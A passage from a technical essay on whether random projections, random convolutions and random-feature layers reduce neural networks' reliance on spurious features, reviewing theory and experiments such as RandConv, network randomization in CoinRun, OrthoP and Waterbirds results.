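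The last column gives the root-mean-square cosine of the angle between the projected features, $1/\sqrt k$. Reversals are common only where the features overlap heavily. With $k=1$ the network receives a single number in which the two features are added together, so it cannot respond to one without responding to the other. A favourable random projection is also hard to recognise without examples in which the features disagree.

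### The cost in noise

Suppose that, besides the two features, inputs contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. Each output of the projection adds up $d$ noise terms of variance $\sigma^2/k$, so its noise variance is $\sigma^2 d/k$. The projection preserves a feature's squared strength on average, so the noise variance grows relative to it by a factor of about $d/k$.

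This effect is called noise folding in compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements. Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, prove that for most measurement schemes in use, noise in the signal has the same effect as measurement noise $d/k$ times as large. *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition* (2011) cites worst-case results for Gaussian noise in which halving the number of measurements doubles the noise relative to the signal, whatever the measurement matrix and recovery method.

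A random projection obscures the weaker feature first. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $k=100$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The spurious feature shifts the input by 3 one way or the other along its direction, and the core feature does the same with a shift of 1. Before the projection, a classifier could identify both features almost without error. Afterwards, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so a classifier could identify the spurious feature correctly 99.9% of the time but the core feature only 84% of the time.

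Suppose the core feature always matches the label and the spurious feature matches it in 95% of the training examples. Before the projection, the best possible classifier uses the core feature and makes almost no mistakes on any group. After the projection, the best possible classifier gives more weight to the spurious feature. Its accuracy is about 96% on average but about 32% on the minority groups. The projection turns a problem like the MNIST-CIFAR pairs into one like Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature is the better predictor.

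A random projection makes complex core features hard to recover, even when they are as strong as the spurious one. To compute the XOR of two numbers, a network has to recover both. If it recovers each correctly with probability $p$, it gets the XOR right with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. In the XOR model, with $d=10{,}000$ and a projection to 100 dimensions, the network can recover $x_3$ correctly at best about 54% of the time and the XOR 50.3% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

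These examples assume noise in every direction, but photographs have more structure. More generally, the noise variance in each output is the total variance of everything other than the features, divided by $k$. If that variation is confined to far fewer than $k$ directions, a network can learn to ignore those directions, and the projection does little damage. *Enhanced Expressive Power and Fast Training of Neural Networks by Random Projections* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2019) relies on this kind of structure. It shows that random projections nearly preserve the distances between inputs that are sparse or lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface, and reports that networks with a random projection at every layer reach accuracy comparable to that of ordinary ones. By the dot-product argument, however, a projection should also offer little protection against spurious features on such data.

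The noise can also help the defence. If the spurious feature is weaker or more complex than the genuine one, like the hard-to-learn watermarks in Marty and colleagues' experiment, the projection obscures the spurious feature first.

### Redrawn projections

A network can adapt to a fixed projection, which is the motive for drawing a new one at every step. With a dense Gaussian matrix, this removes far too much. For a fixed input $x$, each entry of $Rx$ is a sum of independent normal variables with total variance $\|x\|^2/k$, and the entries are independent of one another, so

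$$Rx \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\|x\|^2}{k}\,I_k\right).$$

The input affects this distribution only through its length, so a network without access to $R$ cannot distinguish two photographs of the same length, whatever birds and backgrounds they show. Redrawing the projection therefore removes the core feature along with the spurious one. The only spurious features that survive are those that change the input's length, such as overall brightness.

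Drawing a new matrix only once per batch hardly changes this. An ordinary network processes each example separately, so it cannot make use of the batch sharing a matrix. A method that compared each new input with labelled examples projected with the same $R$ could still work, because the projection roughly preserves distances within the batch.

Another option is to map the result back with the same matrix and give the network $R^\top R x$, which equals $x$ on average. Along any direction $u$ of length one, the result has mean $u\cdot x$ and variance

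$$\frac{\|x\|^2+(u\cdot x)^2}{k}.$$

This amounts to adding noise of variance at least $\|x\|^2/k$ in every direction, so the weaker feature again suffers most.

A redrawn projection therefore needs some structure that spares the core feature. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) treats data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, as averaging over all the versions of an input that a group of transformations can produce. It proves that this averaging reduces variance when the transformations leave the data distribution approximately unchanged. Random rotations of whole images fail that condition badly, because they can turn a photograph into any other image of the same vector length, including one that looks like static.

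For Colored MNIST, a suitable choice would be a random $2\times2$ matrix that mixes the red and green values of every pixel in the same way. It would change the colours unpredictably and almost always leave the digit's shape visible. But anyone who chose such a matrix would already have decided that colour was irrelevant. (Random convolutions apply similar reasoning to texture.)

### Convolutions

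The rotation argument fails for networks and training methods that depend on the original coordinates. In those cases, scrambling the inputs changes what the network learns, which may help or harm.

Convolutional networks are the most important exception for images. They apply the same small filter at every position, so they depend on which pixels are neighbours. Li, Zhang and Arora constructed a task where this dependence helps. The input is $d$ independent normal numbers, and the label is whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. Any rotation-invariant learner needs a number of examples that grows as $d^2$, while a convolutional architecture can learn the task from a fixed number. Convolutional networks also did better in experiments on real photographs, where the label was which of two colour channels was stronger.

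A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a filter that detects a bird's shape in one place detects it everywhere. A dense random projection in front of the network removes this advantage, and the network has to learn the shape separately for each position. An image's average colour may suffer less, because it is a weighted sum of the pixels and a weighted sum of the projected values can still approximate it. Projection is therefore likely to do more harm to the core feature when that feature is a shape and the spurious one is an overall colour. It could help in the opposite case, where the spurious feature is a small mark that moves around the image and the core feature is a broad property of the whole. Both predictions are inferences from how convolutions work, not experimental results.

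### Adam and other coordinate-wise optimisers

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Weights with small gradients then take steps nearly as large as those with big ones, which can help the network learn a weak feature. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a small red patch in the corner of images of the digit 0 and a green one on images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours at test time. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent scored 66.6%, and one trained with Adam scored 86%.

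A rotation can take this protection away. Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam in which every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction depends on the gradient. Suppose that each feature occupies one coordinate and that their gradients are in the ratio 3 to 1. In the original coordinates, sign descent moves equally far along both. After a random rotation in many dimensions, every coordinate contains some of each feature, and the stronger one usually decides the sign. The average movement along the two features then returns to 3 to 1, as in ordinary gradient descent. (About 36% of the step's squared length also goes into directions unrelated to either feature.)

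DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that even a small rotation can have this effect. They used a two-dimensional problem from Vasudeva and colleagues, in which one input separates the classes fairly well with a straight line and the other allows a better, bent boundary. In the original coordinates, Adam learned a bent boundary and gradient descent learned a straight one. After a rotation of $\pi/32$, less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, which was further from the best boundary than the line gradient descent found. DePavia and colleagues prove that, for sign descent under certain conditions on the data, the gradients in the rotated problem have the same sign in both coordinates, so every neuron ends up along the same diagonal.

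This result is close to a direct test of whether a fixed rotation stops a network from relying on a simple feature, and here the rotation made the network rely on it more. However, this is a toy problem, and the simple feature stays predictive throughout. DePavia and colleagues also restored the bent boundary by rotating the weights into a basis computed from the gradients, so the effect of rotation depended on the choice of basis.

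Scrambling might still help Adam in other cases. Adam changes every weight by a similar amount, so a feature spread over many inputs can gain more in total than an equally strong one confined to a few. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, found a related bias in linear regression, where Adam and the similar optimiser Adagrad learned noise before a target that depended on a single input. If this bias favours an image background over a small core feature, a rotation would remove it. On Waterbirds, however, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam had better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent in the original coordinates, so a rotation could remove Adam's advantage on that dataset.

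*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor depend on the choice of coordinates, as Adam does, while gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo do not. Singh studied rotations inside models whose weights form a product of two matrices, but the same algebra applies when a rotation of the inputs acts on the first layer's gradients. The dependence can be large. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a small GPT-2 language model significantly worse after a random rotation of all its weights. That experiment rotated the weights and not the inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about the defence.

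### Sparsity penalties and features in a few coordinates

An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which encourages a model to use few inputs. For a weight vector of length one, the penalty is 1 if the vector uses a single pixel and about $0.8\sqrt d$ if it points in a random direction, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, a random rotation therefore makes the penalty for using a single-pixel feature about 80 times as large. This would help if the feature were a spurious watermark but hurt if it were the core feature.

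The harm can be severe. In a problem from Warmuth and colleagues' 2020 paper, the inputs are orthogonal lists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is always the number at one particular position. After $m$ examples, any rotation-invariant learner has an average squared error of at least about $1-m/d$, so the error is still at least about a half after half of the possible examples. A "spindly" network, which replaces each input weight with a product of two trained numbers, needs far fewer examples because gradient descent on such products tends to find solutions that use few inputs.

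Warmuth and colleagues (2024) tested a spindly network and a fully connected one on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both scored 85% on the original images. When the researchers added as many noise pixels as there were real ones, the spindly network still scored 85%, but the fully connected one fell to 71%. They then also added ten inputs that encoded the correct label. The spindly network reached 100% and made almost no use of the picture, while the fully connected network reached 98% and relied less on the label inputs.

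Those ten label inputs act as a perfect shortcut. The network's preference for few inputs protected it from noise but also made it depend almost entirely on the shortcut. Scrambling the inputs should weaken that dependence and make the network vulnerable to noise again. The experiments did not include missing or wrong label inputs, so the effect on a spurious feature is an inference.

A form of random projection that takes less computation keeps a random $k$ of the $d$ input numbers and drops the rest. Its effect on a feature depends on how many coordinates the feature occupies. Lim and Durrant (2017), in *Linear Dimensionality Reduction in Linear Time*, prove that this method approximately preserves distances between vectors whose length is spread evenly over their coordinates. A vector with a single non-zero entry survives only with probability $k/d$, whereas a dense projection preserves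 its length as well as any other vector's.

If the subset of pixels is redrawn at every step, small features often disappear. Keeping a tenth of the pixels in a 28-by-28 image hides a two-by-two patch completely in about 66% of draws, while the outline of a digit often remains partly visible. That should reduce a network's reliance on the patch. In a bird photograph, the spurious feature is the background, which covers more pixels than the bird, so dropping pixels would tend to leave it recognizable.

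### Averaging and very small projections

Supporters of the defence can reply that it need not rely on a single random projection. Statisticians combine many projections, as in *Random-projection ensemble classification* (2015). The method in *Random-projection ensemble dimension reduction* (2024) applies many low-dimensional projections to the data, fits a regression model after each, keeps the projections that perform best and combines them. In one illustration, it picks the best of 200 projections.

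Simple averaging over many projections tends to restore the original problem, because the average of $R^\top R$ approaches the identity matrix and the features return to their original strengths. A majority vote doesn't help either when the spurious feature is three times as strong as the other feature and $k=2$. The spurious feature is then stronger in 90% of projections, so it wins the vote if each classifier follows the stronger feature.

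Selecting among projections is more promising, but the result depends on the data used to select them. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data favours projections that preserve the spurious feature, because that feature predicts the label there too. Accuracy on minority examples could identify projections that don't preserve it, and of 200 projections with $k=2$, about 20 would make the core feature stronger. However, someone would first have to identify the minority examples, and avoiding that step was one of the defence's main attractions.

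A very small $k$ might also regularise the network by preventing it from memorising its training examples. Once a network has memorised minority images, they no longer push it towards the core feature. A linear classifier with $k$ inputs can match arbitrary target values exactly on at most $k$ examples. With $k=100$ it could not memorise even the 240 or so minority images in Waterbirds, and those it got wrong would continue to penalise reliance on the background. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect some benefit from a projection.

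It applies less well to wide nonlinear networks, which can memorise many examples even from few inputs. Weight penalties, another form of regularisation, can also favour the stronger feature. To produce a given output from a feature of strength $a$, a linear model needs a weight proportional to $1/a$, so a penalty on squared weights is nine times as large for the core feature as for a spurious one three times as strong. A useful $k$ would have to be small enough to prevent memorisation and large enough for the core feature to remain detectable despite the noise, and some datasets may have no such value.

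## Experiments that project the inputs at random

No published experiment appears to have trained a deep network on data with a known spurious feature after passing the inputs through a plain, fixed random projection. The overview of shortcut remedies in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) includes data augmentation, reweighting, extra classification heads, ensembles of biased models and changes to the training objective, but not random projection. The theoretical prediction that a fixed projection helps little is therefore untested on datasets such as Waterbirds.

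The closest evidence concerns rotations. In DePavia and colleagues' two-dimensional problem, a fixed rotation made a network trained with Adam rely more on the simple feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* states that its main theorem, under which a network depends on a single separating direction, holds for any rotation of the data. A direct test would take little compute: it would compare worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the original images, for randomly rotated ones and for projections to several sizes. Including the rotated images would separate the effect of mixing the pixels from the effect of losing information.

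Researchers have tested redrawn projections only with structures that preserve part of the image, because a dense redrawn matrix also removes the core feature. The most common is the *random convolution*, which slides one small random filter over the whole image. Each output pixel is a randomly weighted sum of the colour values in a small patch. A new filter changes the colours and fine patterns but leaves most outlines in place.

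### A shortcut based on brightness

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) came closest to testing the defence against a known spurious feature. It used photographs of dogs and cats that people had sorted by whether the animal was bright or dark. The 10,047 training images showed only bright dogs and dark cats, and the 5,738 test images showed only dark dogs and bright cats. A classifier that used only brightness would score 100% on the training images and 0% on the test images.

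The experiments put a random convolution in front of a ResNet-18 and redrew the convolution's weights at every training step. They also tested several standard ways of altering the training images. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

| Change to the training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 40.3% |
| Random coloured boxes | 95.9% | 41.2% |
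| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 95.2% | 43.5% |
| Inverted pixel values, half the time | 91.0% | 47.1% |
| Greyscale | 96.4% | 70.9% |
| Random convolution | 95.9% | 84.4% |

The filter's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so a random filter reverses the order of two brightness levels as often as it preserves it. Brightness then predicts the label poorly, while the animal's outline is still visible. But inverting the pixel values also reverses brightness, and it helped much less, with results that varied widely between runs, so reversal can't be the whole explanation. Greyscale images, which keep most differences in brightness but lose colour, produced most of the improvement. The original network had probably relied on colour at least as much as on brightness, and the random filter scrambles both.

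This is a demanding test because the training set has no minority examples, so a method that gives them extra weight would have none to use. However, Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size using 1,000 validation images of dark dogs and bright cats. Collecting those images required knowing the spurious feature, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works without this knowledge. An earlier method scored 90.3%, but it used brightness labels and a pretrained network, while Lee and colleagues trained their network from scratch.

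### Network randomization in games

Lee and colleagues designed the random layer mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agents received images from a game or a simulated robot. At each training step, the random layer either left the image unchanged, with probability 0.1, or applied a new random filter three pixels wide. They also added a term that penalises differences between the network's internal response to the altered image and its response to the original:

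$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{policy}} + \beta\,\| h(f(s)) - h(s)\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{policy}}$ is the usual loss for training the agent, $s$ is the image, $f$ is the random layer, $h$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and $\beta$ is 0.002. Once trained, the agent averages its decisions over ten random filters.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the right without hitting obstacles. In one experiment, agents trained on a single level and then played the same level with different backgrounds. The standard agent succeeded every time with the original background but only 34.6% of the time with new ones. The best of the other remedies, random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation, raised this to 43.1%. The random layer raised it to 76.7%, or 78.1% with the penalty added.

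A larger experiment used 500 training levels and 1,000 test levels with new backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles. The success rate was 58.7% with the random layer, compared with 39.8% with random coloured boxes.

The method also worked in two three-dimensional settings. The first was a maze from DeepMind Lab, a research platform with a first-person view. A standard agent scored 55.4 in unfamiliar visual styles after training in one style, and 218.3 after training in 16. An agent with the random layer scored 358.2 after training in only one style. In the second setting, a block-lifting robot task, the standard agent scored 59.2 after training in one style and 168.8 after training in 25, while the agent with the random layer scored 356.8 after training in one.

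These results are weaker evidence about spurious features than the test with dogs and cats. The small CoinRun experiment had only one training background, which couldn't predict the right action because it never changed. The standard agent failed because its internal responses depended on the background's appearance, so new backgrounds disrupted them. In the larger experiment, an agent might have used the background to recognise a memorised level, which would make the background a spurious feature in the full sense, but Lee and colleagues didn't test for this.

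Moving the random layer deeper into the network lowered success in unfamiliar environments. A random filter at the input disturbs colours and small patterns, whereas a deeper one disturbs features the network has already built from them.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method should fail if colour is the core feature. If good and bad objects have the same shape and differ only in colour, a randomly recoloured image doesn't show which is which. They tried a version of CoinRun with gold coins to collect and silver ones to avoid, and the agent still did well. They attribute this to other information the agent could use, such as the coins' locations. If it used location, the random layer made it replace colour with a feature that would be misleading in a game that moved the coins. The agent should still be able to match a coloured key to a door of the same colour, because the random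 layer changes both in the same way.

### Scrambling texture and keeping shape

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, developed a similar method for image classification, called RandConv. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. Choose a filter width $k$ at random from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels.
2. Draw the filter's $9k^2$ weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$, which keeps pixel values in their usual range.
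3. Apply the filter to an image $I$ to get a new colour image $I_{\text{rc}}$ of the same size.
4. In the replacement version, train on $I_{\text{rc}}$ half the time and on $I$ the other half. In the mixing version, train on the blend $\alpha I + (1-\alpha) I_{\text{rc}}$, with $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
5. Optionally, make three altered copies of each image and penalise the network for classifying them differently.

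The penalty in the last step is the *consistency loss*,

$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}(\hat y_j \,\|\, \bar y),$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the list of class probabilities the network gives for copy $j$, $\bar y$ is the average of the three lists, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Xu and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ to 10. The finished network receives ordinary images.

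Shape survives because the filter applies the same random matrix $U$ to every patch of the image. It turns the vector $p$ of colour values in the patch around each pixel into three numbers, $Up$. Two patches with the same texture therefore give the same output, and patches with different textures usually give different outputs. If a uniform wing appears against a uniform sky, both change colour but the edge between them stays in the same place. The filter blends patterns narrower than itself, such as fine feathers, so they look different. A filter one pixel wide changes only the colours.

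Xu and colleagues support this argument with a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, but the lemma guarantees very little with only three output numbers. For 1,000 patches, it allows the projection to multiply some distances by 0.01 and others by 5.8. In real images, 80% of the distances changed by a factor between 0.56 and 2.87. Shapes probably survive mainly because the filter is small and identical everywhere.

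The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Networks trained on three of these styles and classified images in the fourth. All started from AlexNet, an early image classifier, pretrained on photographs from ImageNet.

| Training method | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 60.1% | 64.1% | 55.3% | 66.6% |
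| Greyscale | 83.9% | 61.6% | 62.1% | 60.1% | 66.9% |
| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 84.6% | 59.0% | 61.4% | 62.4% | 66.9% |
| Fixed edge-enhancing filter | 87.1% | 59.5% | 64.4% | 55.4% | 66.6% |
| RandConv, mixing version | 86.6% | 61.7% | 64.1% | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| RandConv, mixing version with consistency loss | 81.8% | 61.1% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

Nearly all the improvement is on sketches, which have no colour and little texture. The consistency loss increases this improvement slightly but lowers performance on photographs by about five points. This fits the idea that the method makes networks rely less on texture, which helps them recognise photographs but not sketches.

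The results on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the objects in ImageNet, are similar. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs classified 10.3% of the sketches correctly. With RandConv, it classified 18.1% correctly in the replacement version and 16.9% in the mixing version. Training on images repainted in the styles of artworks gave 17.6%, but that requires a collection of artworks and a lot of computation beforehand. A ResNet-18 improved from 20.2% to 30.7%.

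Xu and colleagues also measured how often the AlexNet classifies an image by shape when it has the shape of one object and the texture of another. The rate rose from 25% to 48% in the replacement version and to 55% in the mixing version.

When Xu and colleagues used RandConv only when pretraining on ImageNet, and then trained on PACS in the standard way, accuracy on sketches was 69.2% instead of 55.3%. The network had apparently learned features that remained useful after the random convolutions stopped.

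RandConv can substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. On 200 ImageNet classes, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 88.2% to 83.7% with the replacement version and to 72.7% with the mixing version. On artistic pictures of the same classes, it rose from 33.1% to 37.4% and 35.8% respectively. Someone classifying mainly photographs would be better off without RandConv.

Texture is a spurious feature if it predicts the label in photographs but the network will have to classify sketches. But PACS and ImageNet-Sketch change many things at once and don't have majority and minority groups, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from reduced reliance on one spurious feature. RandConv was also motivated partly by standard networks' apparent preference for texture, which *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes. If that paper is right, the improvement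 on sketches still stands but may need a different explanation.

### Larger filters and later versions

A random convolution becomes more like a dense random projection, which mixes the whole image, as its filter gets wider. Choi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, found that accuracy in unfamiliar styles drops sharply with wider filters. Wide filters produce artificial patterns and make objects hard to recognise. This result is the closest experimental support for the theoretical worry that thorough mixing damages the core feature.

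Their remedy is to apply one narrow random filter several times in a row. Three passes of a filter three pixels wide draw on the same seven-by-seven patch as one pass of a filter seven pixels wide, but they give much more weight to the middle. Over three passes, the input pixel at the centre of the patch can influence the output pixel in 49 ways, and a pixel at the corner in only one. In a single wide random filter, the weights at the corner are typically as large as those in the middle. Repeated narrow filters can therefore change an image a great deal while smearing its outlines less than a single wide filter would.

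Choi and colleagues use the same random weights in every pass, because different weights distort the objects more easily. They also make small random shifts to the positions from which the filter takes its pixels, and vary the contrast at random. The network trains on both the original and the altered images, without a consistency loss.

Thaler, Urschler and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization*, adapted random convolution to medical scans and tested how much it gains from information about the labels. They trained networks to outline organs in one type of scan, CT or MR, and tested them on the other. An organ's brightness helps to identify it in CT but can mislead in MR, so it is a spurious feature. They altered each training scan with four random convolutional layers, with filters one or three pixels wide, and redrew the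 weights for every scan.

A single random convolution changes equally bright tissues in the same way, even if they belong to different organs. But the two sides of the heart look alike in MR and different in CT. Thaler and colleagues therefore used the training labels to apply a separate random convolution to each organ. The table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines (100 is a perfect match).

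| Alteration of the training scans | Abdomen, CT to MR | Abdomen, MR to CT | Heart, CT to MR | Heart, MR to CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard changes only | 8.3 | 5.6 | 34.5 | 36.6 |
| One random convolution for the whole scan | 85.4 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| A separate one for each organ, with blended borders | 88.1 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 86.9 |

Almost all the improvement came from the random convolution that ignores the labels. Using the labels added at most a few points, and in one case reduced the score.

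The first attempt at separate convolutions created a new spurious feature. Without blending, each organ had a sharp artificial border that the network could use to find the organ's outline. Real test scans have no such borders, so the scores for abdominal scans fell to 65.3 and 69.5. Randomising an image in a way that depends on its label can therefore add information about the label to the image.

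### Defences against adversarial attacks

Carbone and colleagues defend against adversarial examples with ensembles of networks that receive randomly projected inputs, while Dong and Xu use random projection filters. An earlier defence, which Xu and colleagues cite, used random projections of whole images as data augmentation.

Success against such attacks is not evidence that a method works against spurious features. An attacker typically uses a network's gradient to find a tiny change to the input that will fool it. A random projection that the attacker doesn't know can make this calculation inaccurate, and a change designed for one member of an ensemble may not fool the others. The background of a bird photograph isn't designed to fool any particular network. It is large, present throughout training and predictive of the label, so each network can learn to use it through its own projection,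 and all the members of an ensemble may then make the same mistakes.

Lee and colleagues' results show that an agent can gain much more robustness to unfamiliar visual styles than to adversarial attacks. In the DeepMind Lab maze, their agent scored more than six times as much as a standard agent in unfamiliar styles. But a simple adversarial attack in the familiar style still reduced its score by 50%, compared with 54% for the standard agent. In the small CoinRun experiment, the random layer helped more against the attack, reducing the drop in score from 38.5% to 12%.

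### Removing a subspace that the network uses

A projection can also be chosen to remove particular directions. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* introduces a method of this kind, OrthoP, short for orthogonal projection. Its inputs are not raw pixels but the 2,048 numbers that a pretrained ResNet-50 computes for each image. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network $f$ with one hidden layer on these inputs.
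2. Find the few directions in which the first-layer weights of $f$ are largest, and let $P$ be the projection onto them.
3. Subtract $Px$ from every input $x$ and train a second network on what is left.
4. Average the outputs of the two networks.

On Waterbirds, three directions were enough to determine most of the first network's answers. Replacing everything outside these directions with values from another image changed only 6.8% of the answers, compared with 36% when the three directions were replaced and the rest kept. The second network, which did not have access to these directions, was 89.9% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the first. For the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, removing a single direction reduced accuracy only from 99.7% to 99.0%. The remaining directions therefore contained enough information to predict the label.

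A random projection is very unlikely to remove the spurious feature without also removing much of the core feature. Removing three random directions out of 2,048 removes, on average, about 0.15% of the squared length of any given feature. Removing half of the spurious feature this way would require removing half of all the directions, which on average would also remove half of the core feature.

For an idealised dataset whose features are independent within each class, the researchers prove that the two networks use entirely different features. The experiments show a smaller difference, which they measured as the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network avoided. On Waterbirds, this share was 2.9% for two networks trained independently and 14.5% for the pair trained with OrthoP. With OrthoP, it also rose from 3.9% to 21.2% on a two-class set of ImageNet photographs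 and from zero to 5.6% on the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, although the last figure varied too much between runs to mean much.

On Waterbirds, the second network repeated about 85% of the first network's mistakes. If the first had relied on the background and the second on the bird, they would probably have failed on different images. The second network may have relied on the background too, using the remaining 2,045 directions, or some birds may be hard to classify. Accuracy for each combination of bird and background would help distinguish between these explanations, but the main results don't include it.

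The robustness test added random noise to the 2,048 input numbers. The pair of networks from OrthoP withstood this noise much better than a pair trained independently, and about as well as a pair from an earlier method for training diverse networks. This result is useful, but it provides little evidence about performance on minority groups, because random noise doesn't reverse the relationship between a background and a label.

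OrthoP also cannot identify which feature is spurious. It removes whatever the first network used most. If that was the bird, the second network has to rely more on the background. The average of the two networks may depend less on any single feature, but picking the better network would again require minority examples. The directions can also be difficult to find. With a different scale of initial weights, the first layer doesn't concentrate on a few directions, and the researchers had to search for $P$ with a separate optimisation.

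### Randomness and prior knowledge

The successful random projections are all based on an assumption about which properties of an image matter. A small filter applied identically across the image alters colour and fine texture but mostly preserves outlines, which suits a task where shape is the core feature. Wider filters are just as random, but they preserve less of the shape and work worse.

Some of the benefit doesn't require randomness. In the test with dogs and cats, converting the images to greyscale produced about 70% of the improvement that the random convolution did. Xu and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested them on four other sets of digits, including house numbers. Average accuracy was 53.5% with standard training, 63.6% with a fixed edge-enhancing filter and 72.9% with RandConv, so the fixed filter produced about half of RandConv's gain.

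On the PACS sketches, however, the fixed filter had no effect, while RandConv gained more than 14 points. Random changes seem most valuable when the designer knows what kind of property will vary but not how. The designer doesn't have to specify the colours of future images if the network has learned to cope with thousands of random ones. This knowledge can be quite general, since Thaler and colleagues got nearly all of their improvement by assuming that brightness varies between types of scan.

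The random change still has to match the spurious feature. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares random convolutions with blending in random photographs of places. Random convolutions worked better when the test environments had different colours, and the photographs worked better when the backgrounds were moving videos. Lee and colleagues changed their method for inputs that were positions and speeds instead of images, multiplying each number by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. This preserves the signs of the inputs and doesn't mix them. If mixing is what helps, a dense random matrix would have been easier to justify.

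These experiments also support repeatedly redrawing the projection rather than keeping it fixed. A fixed filter would recolour bright dogs and dark cats the same way every time, so the network could learn the new colours. Training favours the use of shape only when the colours keep changing.

It is uncertain how much a random convolution would help on Waterbirds. It would scramble the colour and texture of water and forest, which should make the background harder to use. But it would also scramble the plumage and leave tree trunks and the horizon visible. Replacing the backgrounds with random ones would suit the problem better, but would require knowing where the bird is in each image.

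## Experiments that fix weights at random or confine them to a random subspace

Random convolutions leave a network free to adjust every weight, but the remaining forms of the defence restrict the weights, either by freezing a random layer or by confining training to a random subspace. Researchers have tested frozen random layers on datasets with a known spurious feature, including Waterbirds. Nobody appears to have done the same for random-subspace training, so the argument for it as a defence relies on a short calculation and on experiments with other aims.

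### Random features on data with a known spurious feature

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues built a dataset for *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) in which each example has 200 input numbers. The first 100 equal the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The other 100 equal a spurious attribute ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attribute matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. A classifier that averages the first 100 numbers gets the label right 84% of the time. One that averages the other 100 identifies the attribute almost perfectly, so it is 90% accurate on the training distribution but almost always wrong on the minority groups, where the attribute and label differ.

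The random-feature model used by Sagawa and colleagues fits a logistic regression to the $k$ numbers $\max(0, Wx)$, where $W$ is the frozen random matrix. They gave all four groups equal total weight in the training loss, so that relying on the attribute alone would not lower it, and varied $k$.

The lowest worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy) was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all its training data. As $k$ grew further, average error fell, but worst-group error rose and levelled off near 55%, which is worse than guessing. The same pattern appeared in two sets of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA. For Waterbirds, the random layer took the outputs of a pretrained ResNet-18 as input, and $k$ ran from 1 to 10,000. The CelebA experiment had no random layer and instead varied the width of a ResNet-10 that learned all its weights.

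| Data | Model | Best worst-group error, small models | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Random features | 28.5% | about 55% |
| Waterbirds | Random features on a pretrained network | 26.6% (at $k=90$) | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | Ordinary ResNet-10 | 25.6% (at the smallest width) | over 60% |

A control experiment linked the damage to the spurious feature. When noise centred on zero replaced the 100 spurious numbers, large models no longer did worse, and one of them had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also did best when the majority and minority groups were the same size.

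Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern by memorisation. A large model can fit every training example by using the spurious attribute and memorising the examples that contradict it, or by using the core feature and memorising the examples where noise makes that feature misleading. In the synthetic data, the first option means memorising the 300 minority examples, and the second means memorising roughly 16% of all 3,000 examples, or about 480. If training favours solutions that memorise less, it will favour the spurious feature. With equal groups, the first option would require memorising 1,500 examples, so training would favour the core feature instead.

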